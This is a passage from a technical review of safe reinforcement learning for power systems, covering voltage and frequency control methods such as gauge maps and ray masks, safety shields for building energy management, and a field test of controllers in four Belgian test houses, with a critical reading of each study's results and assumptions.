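| Training method | Voltages outside the limits | Power loss (kW) | Largest deviation from nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 11.03 | 0.075 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 0.49% | 5.02 | 0.058 |
| SAC with Lagrangian method | 0.41% | 5.40 | 0.061 |
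| Rule-based corrections in training | 0.36% | 5.55 | 0.057 |
| HI-LSAC | 0.00% | 4.41 | 0.049 |

HI-LSAC was the only method without a violation, and it had the lowest losses. The rule-based corrections adjusted only reactive power and were not combined with a Lagrangian method, so the comparison does not show which of these two differences mattered more.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep voltages within limits. A policy that broke a limit on one day in 20 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 random days without a violation. The largest deviation was 0.0489 against a limit of 0.05, so a change in the network could cause a violation. Keeping the corrections on in service would catch many of the unsafe actions that the policy still proposes, but it would require an up-to-date grid model and a few extra simulations per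 decision.

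## Controlling frequency with a policy that can only choose safe actions

Frequency controllers have much less time for each decision than the voltage controllers, which had one to six seconds. A grid's frequency, nominally 60 Hz in North America, falls whenever consumers draw more power than generators supply. Operators generally keep it within a tenth of a hertz of nominal (Tabas and Zhang, 2021, *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*).

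### Less rotating mass, less time

The heavy rotors of conventional generators slow the fall in frequency because they release kinetic energy as they lose speed. Solar panels, batteries and other devices connected through inverters do not inherently do this, as Rahimi, Quint and colleagues explain in *Impact of high penetration of inverter-based generation on system inertia of networks*. Before any controller responds, the frequency changes at roughly

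$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the nominal frequency and $\Delta P$ is the shortfall as a share of generating capacity. $H$ is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply full power. With $H$ = 5 seconds, a shortfall of 2 per cent lowers the frequency by 0.12 Hz per second and uses up the tenth of a hertz in 0.8 seconds. With $H$ = 1 second, the same shortfall uses it up in 0.17 seconds.

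If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers. NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and BPS Reliability Needs White Paper* (2020) concludes that grids with less rotating mass need faster injections of energy, and names Texas and Quebec as the North American grids affected.

Batteries can respond quickly enough to help control frequency, and an inverter can follow almost any rule. Tabas and Zhang point out that most inverters still respond in proportion to the frequency deviation, largely because better rules are hard to design. Reinforcement learning could find such rules, but the limits on frequency are hard constraints. Projecting each action onto the safe set would enforce them, but it would mean solving an optimisation problem every 0.05 seconds, which Tabas and Zhang consider potentially too much computation. They instead build the limits into the policy,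 so that it can only choose safe actions.

### States from which the grid can stay safe

The household shield worked backwards from the end of an outage. Frequency control has no end point, so Tabas and Zhang need a set of states in which the controller can keep the grid indefinitely. The state contains each generator's frequency deviation and rotor angle, which is the rotor's position relative to a steadily turning reference. The model is linear:

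$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + E d_t,$$

where $u$ is the power of the controllable inverters and $d$ is the disturbance from demand and uncontrolled renewables. A *robust controlled-invariant set* $S$ is a set of states in which the controller always has an allowed action that keeps the next state in $S$, whatever the disturbance does within its assumed bounds.

Such a set has to leave out some states that break no limit. Suppose rotor angles must stay within 0.1 radians, and one rotor is at 0.09 radians and turning 0.3 radians per second too fast, a frequency deviation of only 0.05 Hz. After one time step of 0.05 seconds, its angle will be 0.09 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.105 radians. The inverters cannot prevent this, because in the model their power changes the rotor's speed first and its angle only a step later.

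The safe action set contains the actions that keep the state in $S$:

$$\Omega(x) = \{\,u \in U : Ax + Bu + Ed \in S \ \text{ for all } d \in D\,\},$$

where $U$ contains the powers the inverters can deliver and $D$ the possible disturbances. This gives recursive feasibility, since every state in $S$ has a safe action. $S$ has flat sides, and the worst disturbance tightens each side's limit by an amount that the designer can calculate in advance. The safe action set is therefore a list of linear inequalities.

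Finding the largest possible $S$ is difficult. Tabas and Zhang use an existing algorithm that searches for both a large set and a linear controller, $u = Kx$, that keeps the grid inside it. The search runs once, before training.

### From a cube to the safe action set

A neural network's last layer can easily keep every output between −1 and 1. With three inverters, the possible outputs form a cube. The difficulty is mapping each point in the cube to a point in a many-sided safe action set that changes at every step.

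Tabas and Zhang presented their first solution in a 2021 workshop paper, *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*. Any state in $S$ is a weighted average of the set's corners. Applying the same weights to actions that are safe at those corners gives a safe action for the state. The network proposed the weights, and a short iterative procedure made small corrections until they were valid. The average number of iterations fell from 10 to 7 during training, but the method could reach only some of the safe actions.

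The later paper replaces the iteration with a formula. It starts from the *gauge function*, which measures how far a point lies from zero relative to the boundary of a set $Q$. If the inequalities $F_i^\top w \le g_i$ describe the set, then

$$\gamma_Q(w) = \max_i \frac{F_i^\top w}{g_i}.$$

A value of 0.5 means halfway to the boundary, and 1 means on it. The *gauge map* turns a network output $v$ into

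$$G(v \mid Q) = \frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty}{\gamma_Q(v)}\; v,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the largest entry of $v$, ignoring signs. The result points in the same direction as $v$ and lies the same fraction of the way to the boundary of $Q$ as $v$ does to the surface of the cube. An output of zero stays at zero.

The formula needs zero to be inside the set, so the policy first shifts the safe action set by a known interior point. The linear controller supplies one at every step. If ψ is the neural network, the complete policy is

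$$\pi(x) = Kx + G\bigl(\psi(x) \mid \Omega(x) - Kx\bigr).$$

Take the two batteries on the 80 kW connection again, and suppose that they can only discharge and that the interior point is 20 and 20 kW. The changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ from this point must each be at least −20, and their sum can be at most 40. The gauge function is therefore

$$\gamma(w) = \max\left(-\frac{w_1}{20},\ -\frac{w_2}{20},\ \frac{w_1+w_2}{40}\right).$$

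For an output of (0.5, 0.5), the gauge is 1/40 and the largest entry is 0.5, so the map multiplies the output by 20. This raises each battery's power by 10 kW, from 20 kW to 30 kW.

| Network output | Multiplier | Executed action (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 20 | 30 and 30 |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 40 and 40 |
| (1, 0) | 40 | 60 and 20 |
| (1, −1/3) | 60 | 80 and 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 20 | 0 and 0 |

The second output lands exactly on the limit, and the fourth gives the cheapest way to deliver 80 kW in the original example.

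Different outputs always give different actions, which avoids action aliasing. Outputs in different directions change the action in different directions, and outputs in the same direction move it different fractions of the distance to the boundary. For example, lowering the output from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) reduces the total from 80 to 76 kW, so the agent can learn whether less power would be better. Training gradients can also pass through the formula, and standard software can handle its kinks, such as those where a different limit becomes the tightest.

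### Safe choices change too

Projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged, but the gauge map rescales every output, so its corrections are not minimal. If the connection's rating falls from 80 to 60 kW, an output of (0.5, 0.5) gives 25 and 25 kW, although 30 and 30 kW would still be allowed. Adding the map to a finished controller would therefore change its safe decisions, so the network has to train with the map.

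The scaling is also uneven. In the example, (1, 0) raises the first battery's power by 40 kW, but (−1, 0) lowers it by only 20 kW. If the linear controller's action is close to a limit, outputs toward that limit have little effect.

Actions exactly on a limit are also hard to reach. The usual smooth final layer approaches 1 without reaching it, and at 0.99 the batteries deliver 79.6 kW. Schneider and Kuhn (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* for a related one-to-one map that accepts network outputs of any size. To reach a best action on the boundary, the network's output would have to grow without limit.

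Schneider and Kuhn also consider pulling only the unsafe outputs back towards the interior point, as the dispatch method in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* does. This leaves safe outputs unchanged but maps all unsafe outputs along the same line to one action, so aliasing returns. They tested their map on problems such as choosing an investment portfolio, not on frequency control.

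### Three generators and three inverters

Tabas and Zhang tested the gauge map on a modified IEEE 9-bus system, a small standard grid model, with three generators, three controllable inverter-based devices and three fluctuating loads. They used DDPG to train the policy to minimize a combination of angle deviations, frequency deviations and inverter power use. Training ran for 200 episodes of 100 steps, or 1,000 simulated seconds in total.

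The baseline was a DDPG agent with a soft penalty for violating the state limits. Early in training, it exceeded the angle limit of 0.1 radians. It later learned to stay within the limit, but broke constraints again in testing. The policy with the gauge map broke none in training or in a test with the same starting conditions and disturbances. According to Tabas's poster on *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, it also earned better rewards than the baseline.

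The gauge-map policy also had a lower control cost than the linear controller $Kx$ in several test runs. This is a fairly weak comparison, because the algorithm chose that controller to make the safe set large, not to keep the control cost low. The results are curves from example runs, so it is hard to judge how large or consistent the advantage is. The simulated grid followed the same linear equations as the shield model, so the absence of violations supports the mathematics and the code but is little evidence of how well the linear model describes a real grid.

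The workshop version tested a simpler system, one generator connected to a much larger grid, but its simulation included a nonlinear term. The paper reports safe operation throughout training, while Tabas and Zhang claim only "far fewer" violations than the soft-penalty baseline in their slides. Small violations would not be surprising, because the iteration stops once it is within a set tolerance.

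### Is projection too slow?

The 9-bus study gives no run times, but Tabas and Zhang reported some a year later in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022). They tested a network that planned five steps at once on a non-grid control problem with three state variables and two inputs. The gauge-map version took 1.5 milliseconds per solution, and its objective value was 0.7 per cent above the optimum. The projection version took 24 milliseconds, and its objective value was 1.0 per cent above the optimum.

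Both times would fit into a 50-millisecond control step, as would PROF's projection for 21 inverters. The argument against projection is stronger when the computation has to run on the inverter itself. In *Safe Trajectory Gradient Flow Control of a Grid-Interfacing Inverter* (2026), solving a quadratic program took longer on average than the simulation step, even on a processor much more powerful than an inverter's.

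Researchers still use projection for frequency support. *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (2026) projects a storage system's actions onto a set that keeps the converter and the grid stable together. The paper reports no violations, but neural networks estimate the stable region, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their estimate is.

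### What the guarantee assumes

The gauge map requires a safe action set that is convex, closed and bounded, with a known interior point. If a generator must either be off or run at 30 kW or more, its allowed outputs do not form a convex set. The linear controller supplies the interior point, but Tabas and Zhang acknowledge in their later paper that some systems have no suitable linear controller. They propose a piecewise linear function for those systems.

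The disturbance must also stay within its assumed bounds, which Tabas and Zhang estimate from the capacity of the uncontrolled loads and generators. If the bounds don't account for the sudden loss of a power station, such a loss could push the grid out of $S$. A designer can treat errors in the linear model as additional disturbances, but this widens the bounds and makes $S$ smaller. If the bounds are too wide, no such set exists. A line outage changes the model itself, and Tabas and Zhang leave robustness to such changes for future work.

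The policy also needs every generator's angle and frequency at each step. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) avoids this requirement by adding a local safety filter to the ordinary controller in each inverter. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) describes open problems with such filters. The filters must remain feasible when power and stored energy are limited, and calculating how fast the frequency is changing can amplify measurement noise.

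### Masking continuous actions

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, developed three similar methods for general control tasks. Their *ray mask* moves every proposal towards the centre of the safe action set, in proportion to the distances to the two boundaries:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and the two λ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edges of the safe action set and the full action range. This is the gauge map with the full action range in place of the cube. If each battery can deliver up to 80 kW and the centre is again 20 kW for each, the ray mask and projection compare as follows.

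| Proposed action (kW) | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | 45 and 35 | 35.2 and 31.4 |
| 70 and 60 | 45 and 35 | 38.5 and 34.8 |
| 45 and 35 | 45 and 35 | 30.4 and 26.3 |

The *generator mask* represents the safe action set as a zonotope and lets the agent choose the scaling factors β directly. This needs only a matrix multiplication, but when there are more factors than devices, different choices of factors can give the same action. The *distributional mask* cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the safe action set.

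Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on steering a point around an obstacle, steadying two simulated drones and making a simulated robot walk. None of the tasks involved a power system. In the steering task, the mean return was −71 for ordinary PPO, −60 when unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones, −20 with the ray mask and 19 with the generator mask. On the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as masking. In the walking task, computation took 1.6 times as long as ordinary PPO with the generator mask, 2.7 times as long with the ray mask and about 170 times as long with the distributional mask. The study did not include projection, so it does not show whether masking or projection leads to better learning.

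### When the safe set is too large to compute

All these methods need the safe action set first, and computing an invariant set becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. The 9-bus model has six state variables, two for each generator, so a grid with 50 generators would have 100.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, certify only a small region around a steady operating point instead of computing the whole safe set in advance. Within this region, a linear controller can keep the system safe. They then train a fallback policy to bring the system into the region from as many states as possible. At each step, the shield simulates the fallback policy and projects the agent's proposed action onto the set of actions after which the fallback policy can still return the system safely to the region. A poor fallback policy makes the safe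 set smaller, but the safety guarantee does not depend on how well the policy was trained.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle that had to stay in its lane and on a drone, with ten state variables, that had to fly a loop below a ceiling. All 10,000 test runs on each task were safe. The trained fallback policy could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant drone states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed policy. When the projection was removed after training, every run had safety violations. Adding it only after training kept the drone safe but made its tracking errors 41 to 45 per cent larger.

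Each decision took between 0.34 and 0.82 milliseconds, including the projection. This weakens the claim that optimisation is too slow for frequency control, although the measurements come from a data-centre graphics processor, not an inverter.

Yun and colleagues did not test the method on a power system, and their guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known exactly and that there are no random disturbances. In frequency control, unpredictable changes in demand and generation are the main problem, so the simulated return would have to succeed for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. Tabas and Zhang's set already accounts for all such disturbances, but they have demonstrated it only on small grids.

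## Managing energy in buildings: from simulation to four test houses

A test on real equipment can reveal errors in the shield model, which the 9-bus frequency test could not do. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the engineering company ABB have since run a shield on real batteries and solar panels, in four reproductions of a house's electrical circuit. They had developed the shield in two simulation studies of a larger site that supplies both electricity and heat.

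### Heat with no outside supply

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a battery and a hot-water tank that stores heat. The heat comes from a gas boiler, an electric heat pump and a combined heat and power unit, which burns gas to produce both heat and electricity. Every 15 minutes, an agent sets the output of the three heat sources and the charging or discharging of the battery and tank.

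The site's grid connection can cover any shortage of electricity, but the site has no outside supply of heat. Heat production must therefore match demand, which is the most important constraint here.

Their shield, SafeFallback, predicts how much heat a proposed action will deliver. If the total is within 15 per cent of demand, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise, a fallback policy runs the combined unit first and uses the boiler for any remaining demand. With a demand of 0.8 MW, for example, a proposal must deliver between 0.68 and 0.92 MW to pass. If the agent proposes 1.0 MW, the shield discards the whole proposal and runs the combined unit at 0.8 MW.

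Even a rule this simple needs checking. The combined unit can deliver at most 1.0 MW, so at a demand of 1.1 MW, under the rule the boiler must supply 0.1 MW, which is below its minimum of 0.2 MW. Leaving the boiler off would leave production 9 per cent below demand, which is within the tolerance. Running the combined unit at 0.9 MW and the boiler at 0.2 MW would meet demand exactly.

Ceusters and colleagues describe the heat balance as a hard constraint, but SafeFallback enforces the wider limit of 15 per cent. Without a tolerance, the fallback policy would make nearly every decision, because an agent's proposal almost never matches demand exactly.

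They scored each agent on energy cost plus a penalty for heat mismatch, relative to a trained agent without a shield, where higher is better. SafeFallback scored 94.6 per cent before training and 102.9 per cent after. The unshielded agent started at 35.5 per cent, and its heat mismatch fell from 146 to 21 per cent of demand but never came within the tolerance.

With SafeFallback, the mismatch rose from 7.0 to 10.1 per cent during training. Before training, most decisions came from the fallback policy, which aims to meet demand exactly. The trained agent produced slightly too little heat, which saves fuel and still passes the check. These figures are totals over the test week, so they do not show whether every step was within 15 per cent.

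A second method, GiveSafe, makes the agent propose new actions until one passes the safety check. It needs no fallback policy, but an untrained agent took 2.3 seconds on average, and up to 52 seconds, to make a decision. After training, the agent using GiveSafe scored 98.2 per cent, lower than the unshielded agent.

### Correct a near miss, replace a wild proposal

A projection shield can enforce an exact balance because it calculates set points that add up to the demand. It is weakest at the start of training, when the agent proposes random settings. The closest feasible action to a random proposal usually runs every device a little, regardless of cost.

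Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, therefore combined projection with the fallback policy. Their shield, OptLayerPolicy, first calculates the projection Φ(a) and then checks how far it had to move the proposal:

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} \Phi(a) & \text{if } \tfrac12\lVert \Phi(a)-a\rVert^2 \le h,\\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

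The designer chooses the threshold $h$. The idea is that a small correction probably keeps most of what was good about a proposal, while a large one leaves an action that is safe but arbitrary. The heat sources must either be off or run above a minimum, so the projection is a mixed-integer program.

The researchers compared this shield with SafeFallback and with OptLayer, an earlier projection shield without a fallback policy. They trained each agent for ten simulated years, in five runs, and tested it on one week. The last row shows an adaptive version of OptLayerPolicy that also learns from data how the equipment behaves. All scores are again relative to the trained agent without a shield.

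| | Score before training | Heat mismatch before | Score after training | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35.7% | 146.0% | 100.0% | 22.3% |
| OptLayer (projection only) | 86.1% | 8.0% | 103.4% | 6.1% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 7.0% | 102.8% | 9.9% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 7.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% |
| Adaptive version | 92.2% | 7.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% |

About 5 percentage points of the mismatch come from the simulation, which leaves out the fast local controllers that would correct small errors within each 15-minute step. The projection shields' mismatch is therefore close to the lowest possible in this simulation.

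Adding the fallback policy to projection raised the starting score from 86.1 to 92.4 per cent but made no real difference after training. This is unsurprising, because a trained agent rarely proposes actions so far from feasible that the fallback policy is needed.

The fallback policy scored 97.2 per cent on its own, better than any shielded agent before training. After ten simulated years, the best agent's combined cost and penalty was only about 7 per cent lower than the simple rule's. An engineer who already has a good rule should weigh this gain against the effort of training.

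The shielded agents differ little after training, and the published averages over five runs include no measure of variation. The unshielded agent also used different settings for the learning algorithm. The evidence that shields prevent large heat mismatches is strong, but the ranking of the shields is uncertain.

Unusually, both studies also give the agent two training records after an intervention. One contains the executed action and its reward, and the other contains the proposed action and the same reward minus a fixed penalty. Because the penalty is the same however far the proposed action was from being safe, it discourages unsafe proposals but does not resolve action aliasing.

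### Learning the constraint functions

To check the heat balance, the shield needs an estimate of how much heat each device delivers at a given setting. For the boiler and the combined unit, a straight line is accurate to within 1 per cent of the device's range on average. The heat pump's output depends on several temperatures, and the tank's on how hot the water is, so the simple formulas for these two were off by 3.6 and 4.2 per cent respectively.

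The adaptive version, GreyOptLayerPolicy, adds a learned correction to each of these formulas:

$$c(s,a) = \bar c(s,a) + \hat c(s,a).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the engineer's formula and $\hat c$ is a small neural network trained on past operation. For the heat pump, the inputs are the setting and the heat delivered in the previous step. For the tank, the inputs also include its charge and the previous heat demand. The software retrained both networks weekly for the first month and every four weeks after that. Over two years of data, the average error fell to 1.1 per cent for the heat pump and 2.2 per cent for the tank.

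The better model lowered costs. The agent used the heat pump more when electricity was cheap, and ran the combined unit and stored the surplus heat when electricity was expensive. It overtook ordinary OptLayerPolicy after about seven months of simulated operation but, like the other agents, still used the battery poorly.

Heat mismatch did not improve, even though the constraint functions became two to three times as accurate. Ceusters and colleagues explain that producing less heat always saves money, so the agent pushes against the heat limit and exploits any remaining error. With the less accurate functions, the shield also penalised some safe proposals, which made the agent more cautious.

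The learned correction has no proven error bound either. The networks train on executed actions, so they may be inaccurate for actions that the shield has rarely allowed. A strict guarantee would need a margin for this error, as with the voltage shields that use learned sensitivities.

Solving the projection with neural networks inside it is also slow. It took 1.9 seconds on average and up to 10, while OptLayerPolicy averaged about 0.26 seconds and SafeFallback 0.06. All three are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes, but the shield in the four test houses had to run every five seconds.

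### Four houses and a Belgian tariff

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested OptLayerPolicy with fixed constraint functions in four unoccupied houses. Each house had a real battery (3.6 to 15.3 kWh), real solar panels and an official electricity meter. Electric heaters reproduced the recorded consumption of a household and the charging of an electric car at up to 7.4 kW.

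Four controllers each set the power of the battery and the car charger every 15 minutes.

- A set of fixed rules charged the car at full power as soon as it was plugged in. The battery stored surplus solar power and discharged to meet demand, which engineers call self-consumption.
- A decision tree chose the set points through a few if-then questions, for example about the electricity price. An algorithm had simulated a million candidate trees for each training run and kept the best.
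- Model predictive control (MPC) used forecasts to plan up to the end of the test day, carried out the first step and then planned again.
- A learning agent used TD3. It had first imitated the fixed rules on three months of data and then continued to learn in the houses.

Every controller used the same shield, which limited the battery and the charger to their rated powers and kept the power exchanged with the grid below 9.2 kW in either direction. If a correction was too large, a fallback policy put the battery into self-consumption mode and calculated the highest safe charging power for the car.

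Because the houses had different equipment, the controllers swapped houses every day at 15:00. There are 24 ways to assign four controllers to four houses, and the researchers tested each twice. This gave 48 test days, 12 for each controller in each house. Every battery had to be full at the swap, so the test forced it to charge beforehand if necessary.

The tariff was a dynamic contract from a Belgian supplier. The energy price followed the hourly wholesale market, and each imported kWh also cost 11.4 cents in network charges and taxes. At a wholesale price of 8 cents, a household paid 21 cents to import a kWh and received 7 cents for exporting one. It also paid a monthly charge of 3.50 euros per kW for its highest average import over any 15 minutes.

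### Equal costs for three controllers

| | Rules | Decision tree | MPC | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over 48 days (euros) | 171.7 | 171.7 | 172.8 | 216.1 |
| Grid imports (kWh) | 595 | 639 | 695 | 992 |
| Grid exports (kWh) | 91 | 142 | 191 | 458 |
| Energy above the grid limit (Wh) | 408.4 | 27.1 | 295.5 | 593.9 |

The first three controllers had costs within 0.6 per cent of each other, while the learning agent cost 25.5 per cent more. It imported almost 400 kWh more than the rule-based controller and exported most of that extra energy again. At 11.4 cents per kWh, the network charges and taxes on the extra imports come to 45 euros, which is about the whole difference in cost.

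Each house had its own agent, which made only 1,152 decisions in the 12 days and so had little time to learn. Its reward also left out the monthly peak charge. In three houses the agent moved closer to the best possible plan during the test, but in the fourth it did not. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that training would cost a household 334 euros in higher bills if the agent improved steadily and caught up with MPC after two years. This figure is rough because the two years come from an earlier simulation.

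The other three controllers cost the same partly by coincidence. The MPC software contained several errors. In one case, solar measurements arrived in the wrong order, so the controller predicted sunshine at midnight and charged the car too fast. Reproducing the errors in simulation raised the MPC controller's cost from 157.8 to 165 euros. The decision tree for the third house was trained on data from January to March and charged the battery from midnight onwards, which suited winter but not spring. Self-consumption would have saved 10.50 euros in that house. A simulated plan made with perfect forecasts cost about 138 euros, so all four controllers could have performed much better.

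### Why the shield let the limit be broken

Even with the shield, every controller exceeded the grid limit at times. The excess was small. The learning agent's total of 593.9 Wh over 48 days is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 500 watts for 71 minutes. But the shield was supposed to prevent any excess, and the reasons it failed would apply in many real homes.

The main cause was how the batteries behaved when nearly empty. Two of them stopped discharging at 5 per cent, and one of these also lost 500 watts of power at 10 per cent. A third could discharge below 10 per cent only without interruption. If it paused at 8 per cent, it would not discharge again until it had charged above 10. The researchers found none of this in the manufacturers' documentation, and the shield model did not include it.

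Suppose a house uses 3 kW, the car charges at 7.4 kW and the battery supplies 2 kW. The house then imports 8.4 kW, and the shield does not need to intervene. If the battery cuts out, imports rise to 10.4 kW. A shield that still includes the battery's 2 kW in its calculation will not reduce the car's charging.

The next cause was the heaters that stood in for the household and the car. Their actual consumption differed from the set value by 150 to 200 watts, partly because heaters draw different amounts of power when cold and when warm. This error came from the test equipment and would not occur in the same form in an occupied house.

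Measurement delays came third. The readings for solar power, battery and grid arrived from different systems at different times, so when a cloud passed, the shield could combine a new value with an old one. The resulting errors were sometimes large but brief. Finally, one battery took 35 to 40 seconds to settle at a new set point, while the shield recalculated every five seconds. In normal operation, the remaining modelling errors were only 10 to 20 watts.

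A different modelling error had more serious consequences. The shield limited active power, but a circuit breaker responds to total current, which also depends on reactive power. The third house's main breaker tripped because the current was too high for too long. Halfway through the test, the researchers changed the shield to limit active and reactive power together, which lowered the permitted active power to about 8.7 kW. They still counted violations only when active power exceeded 9.2 kW, so the figures do not show how often the houses exceeded the new limit.

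Ruddick and colleagues excluded from their results 19 days on which equipment or software failed, including two lost after the breaker tripped. This is reasonable for comparing costs, but it leaves the shield's clearest failure out of the violation totals.

### What the shield did for the other controllers

The shield intervened most often for the fixed rules. Under these rules, the battery emptied early in the evening while the car was charging at full power, and the car and the household together could then exceed the limit. The shield responded by slowing the car's charging. The test itself caused part of the problem, because the forced charging before 15:00 sometimes coincided with a car-charging session.

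The shield also intervened surprisingly often for MPC, which already included the grid limit in its plan. The controller used the same incorrect battery model as the shield, so it planned to use power that a nearly empty battery could not deliver. More generally, a model-based shield can catch a controller's bad decisions, but it is likely to miss errors that come from a wrong model they both use.

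The decision tree needed the fewest interventions because its training included the tariff's peak charge, which led it to charge the car more slowly. The one notable exception was half an hour in which the household alone used 5 kW.

The shield also corrected set points between decisions for all four controllers. A set point that is safe when the controller chooses it can become unsafe a minute later if the sun disappears, and the shield could correct it within seconds. The number of violations this prevented is unknown because none of the controllers ran without the shield. The shield's solver failed in about 0.03 per cent of runs, or some 250 of the roughly 829,000 runs for each controller, and the researchers could not find a clear cause.

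### A formula that lets changes cancel

The published description of the shield contains a likely mistake. Instead of squaring the change to each device separately, the formula in the field study adds the changes first and then squares the total:

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert (a^{\text{exec}}_{\text{battery}} - a_{\text{battery}}) + (a^{\text{exec}}_{\text{car}} - a_{\text{car}})\bigr\rVert^2.$$

If a house uses 1.5 kW while its battery charges at 1.5 kW and its car at 7.4 kW, the total of 10.4 kW is 1.2 kW over the limit. The usual formula slows the charging of the battery and the car by 0.6 kW each. However, the study's equations count power from the battery and power to the car as positive. Slowing the battery's charging therefore changes its set point by +0.6 kW, while slowing the car's charging changes its set point by −0.6 kW, so the printed formula gives zero.

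The formula also gives zero for a change of 3 kW to each device, which would cut the car to 4.4 kW and make the battery discharge at 1.5 kW. Reducing only the car by 1.2 kW is a much smaller change, yet the formula penalises it. The solver could therefore return an unnecessarily large correction, or change a proposal that was already safe. The result would still stay within the grid limit, because the limit is a separate constraint.

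The threshold for the fallback policy is also unclear, because Ruddick and colleagues set it to 1,000,000 without giving a unit. If the set points are in watts and the shield uses the normal formula, this corresponds to changing both devices by 1 kW. But the equations express the set points as fractions of rated power, and on that scale no correction could reach a million. With the printed formula, large opposite changes would not count towards the threshold. The 2023 study has the normal formula, so the printed one may be a misprint, but it is unclear from the article which version ran in the houses.

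### When projection becomes clipping

The grid limit in the four houses applied to the battery and the car together, so the shield had to divide each correction between them. This is unnecessary if every constraint depends on only one device. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses constraints of this kind in a simulated house in Wellington, New Zealand, with solar panels, a 13.5 kWh battery, a heat pump and an electric car.

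Their shield enforces two constraints. The car must be at least 80 per cent charged when it leaves, and the indoor temperature must stay between 20 and 24 °C while people are at home. The first depends only on the car charger and the second only on the heat pump, so the shield can find the closest safe action without a solver. It moves one or both of the proposed settings just far enough to meet the constraints.

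For the car, the shield works backwards from the departure. If $n$ hours of charging remain after the present one, the charge at the end of this hour must be at least

$$80\% - n\,\Delta_{\max},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the most that the charger can add in an hour, here about 10 percentage points. With three hours remaining, the car needs about 50 per cent. If it is at 45 per cent and the agent proposes to discharge it into the house, the shield charges it at 3.6 kW instead.

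The shield handles heating the same way. In the model, each kW of heat pump power raises the temperature by 1 °C within the hour. If the room is at 20.2 °C and it is 8 °C outside, the temperature would fall to 19.6 °C without heating. The shield therefore raises any proposed power below 0.41 kW to that value.

Yuan and colleagues trained the agent with a Lagrangian method, using a stricter target than usual to limit the probability of bad weeks and allow for changes in driving habits. They trained it on data from 2023 and tested it on 2024 with imperfect weather and price forecasts.

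| | Annual cost (NZ dollars) | Hours outside the comfort range | Days with too little charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with shield | 3,266 | 103 | 0 |
| Rules | 3,575 | 329 | 0 |
| PPO with a comfort projection | 3,062 | 726 | 0 |
| PPO with penalties only | 3,260 | 3,325 | 73 |
| MPC | 2,683 | 1,443 | 4 |

The shielded agent cost 8.6 per cent less to run than the rule-based controller, the only other one that met the researchers' safety criteria. MPC was much cheaper but left the house too cold or too warm for a sixth of the year. With perfect forecasts, MPC's discomfort fell to 103 hours, so the heat pump probably could not have prevented most of the discomfort that remained under the shielded agent.

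Further tests, with perfect forecasts, indicate that the shield was mainly responsible for maintaining comfort and keeping the car charged. Without it, discomfort rose from 104 to 877 hours and the car left with too little charge on 122 days. Adding the shield only after training met the charging target every day but left 196 hours of discomfort. That version cost 3,070 dollars a year, compared with 3,273 for the more comfortable version that also trained with the shield.

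The stricter Lagrangian target made little difference while the shield was active. The penalty weights stayed at zero throughout training, and removing the allowance for changed driving habits barely changed the violations. When trained and tested without the car's charging rule, the agent missed the charging target on 214 days a year, so it had not learned to charge the car reliably by itself.

The guarantee for the car depends on knowing when it will leave. Yuan and colleagues put the departure time into the shield's formula without explaining how a real shield would obtain it, while MPC had to plan with an average departure at 08:00. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from this extra information. In a real home, the driver would have to enter the time, and someone who left two hours early might find the car only 60 per cent charged.

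## Running a remote wind and diesel microgrid

The shield in the Wellington house could treat the car charger and the heat pump separately, because each constraint concerned only one of them. A village that generates its own electricity is harder to protect, because some rules concern a single machine and others a pair of machines or the whole network, and a command that satisfies one rule can break another. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) gives each part of the network its own small shield and arranges the shields in a hierarchy. Three of the five researchers work at the research institute of Hydro-Québec, a utility that wants to reduce the fuel burned in Quebec's off-grid villages.

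### When a generator can be off

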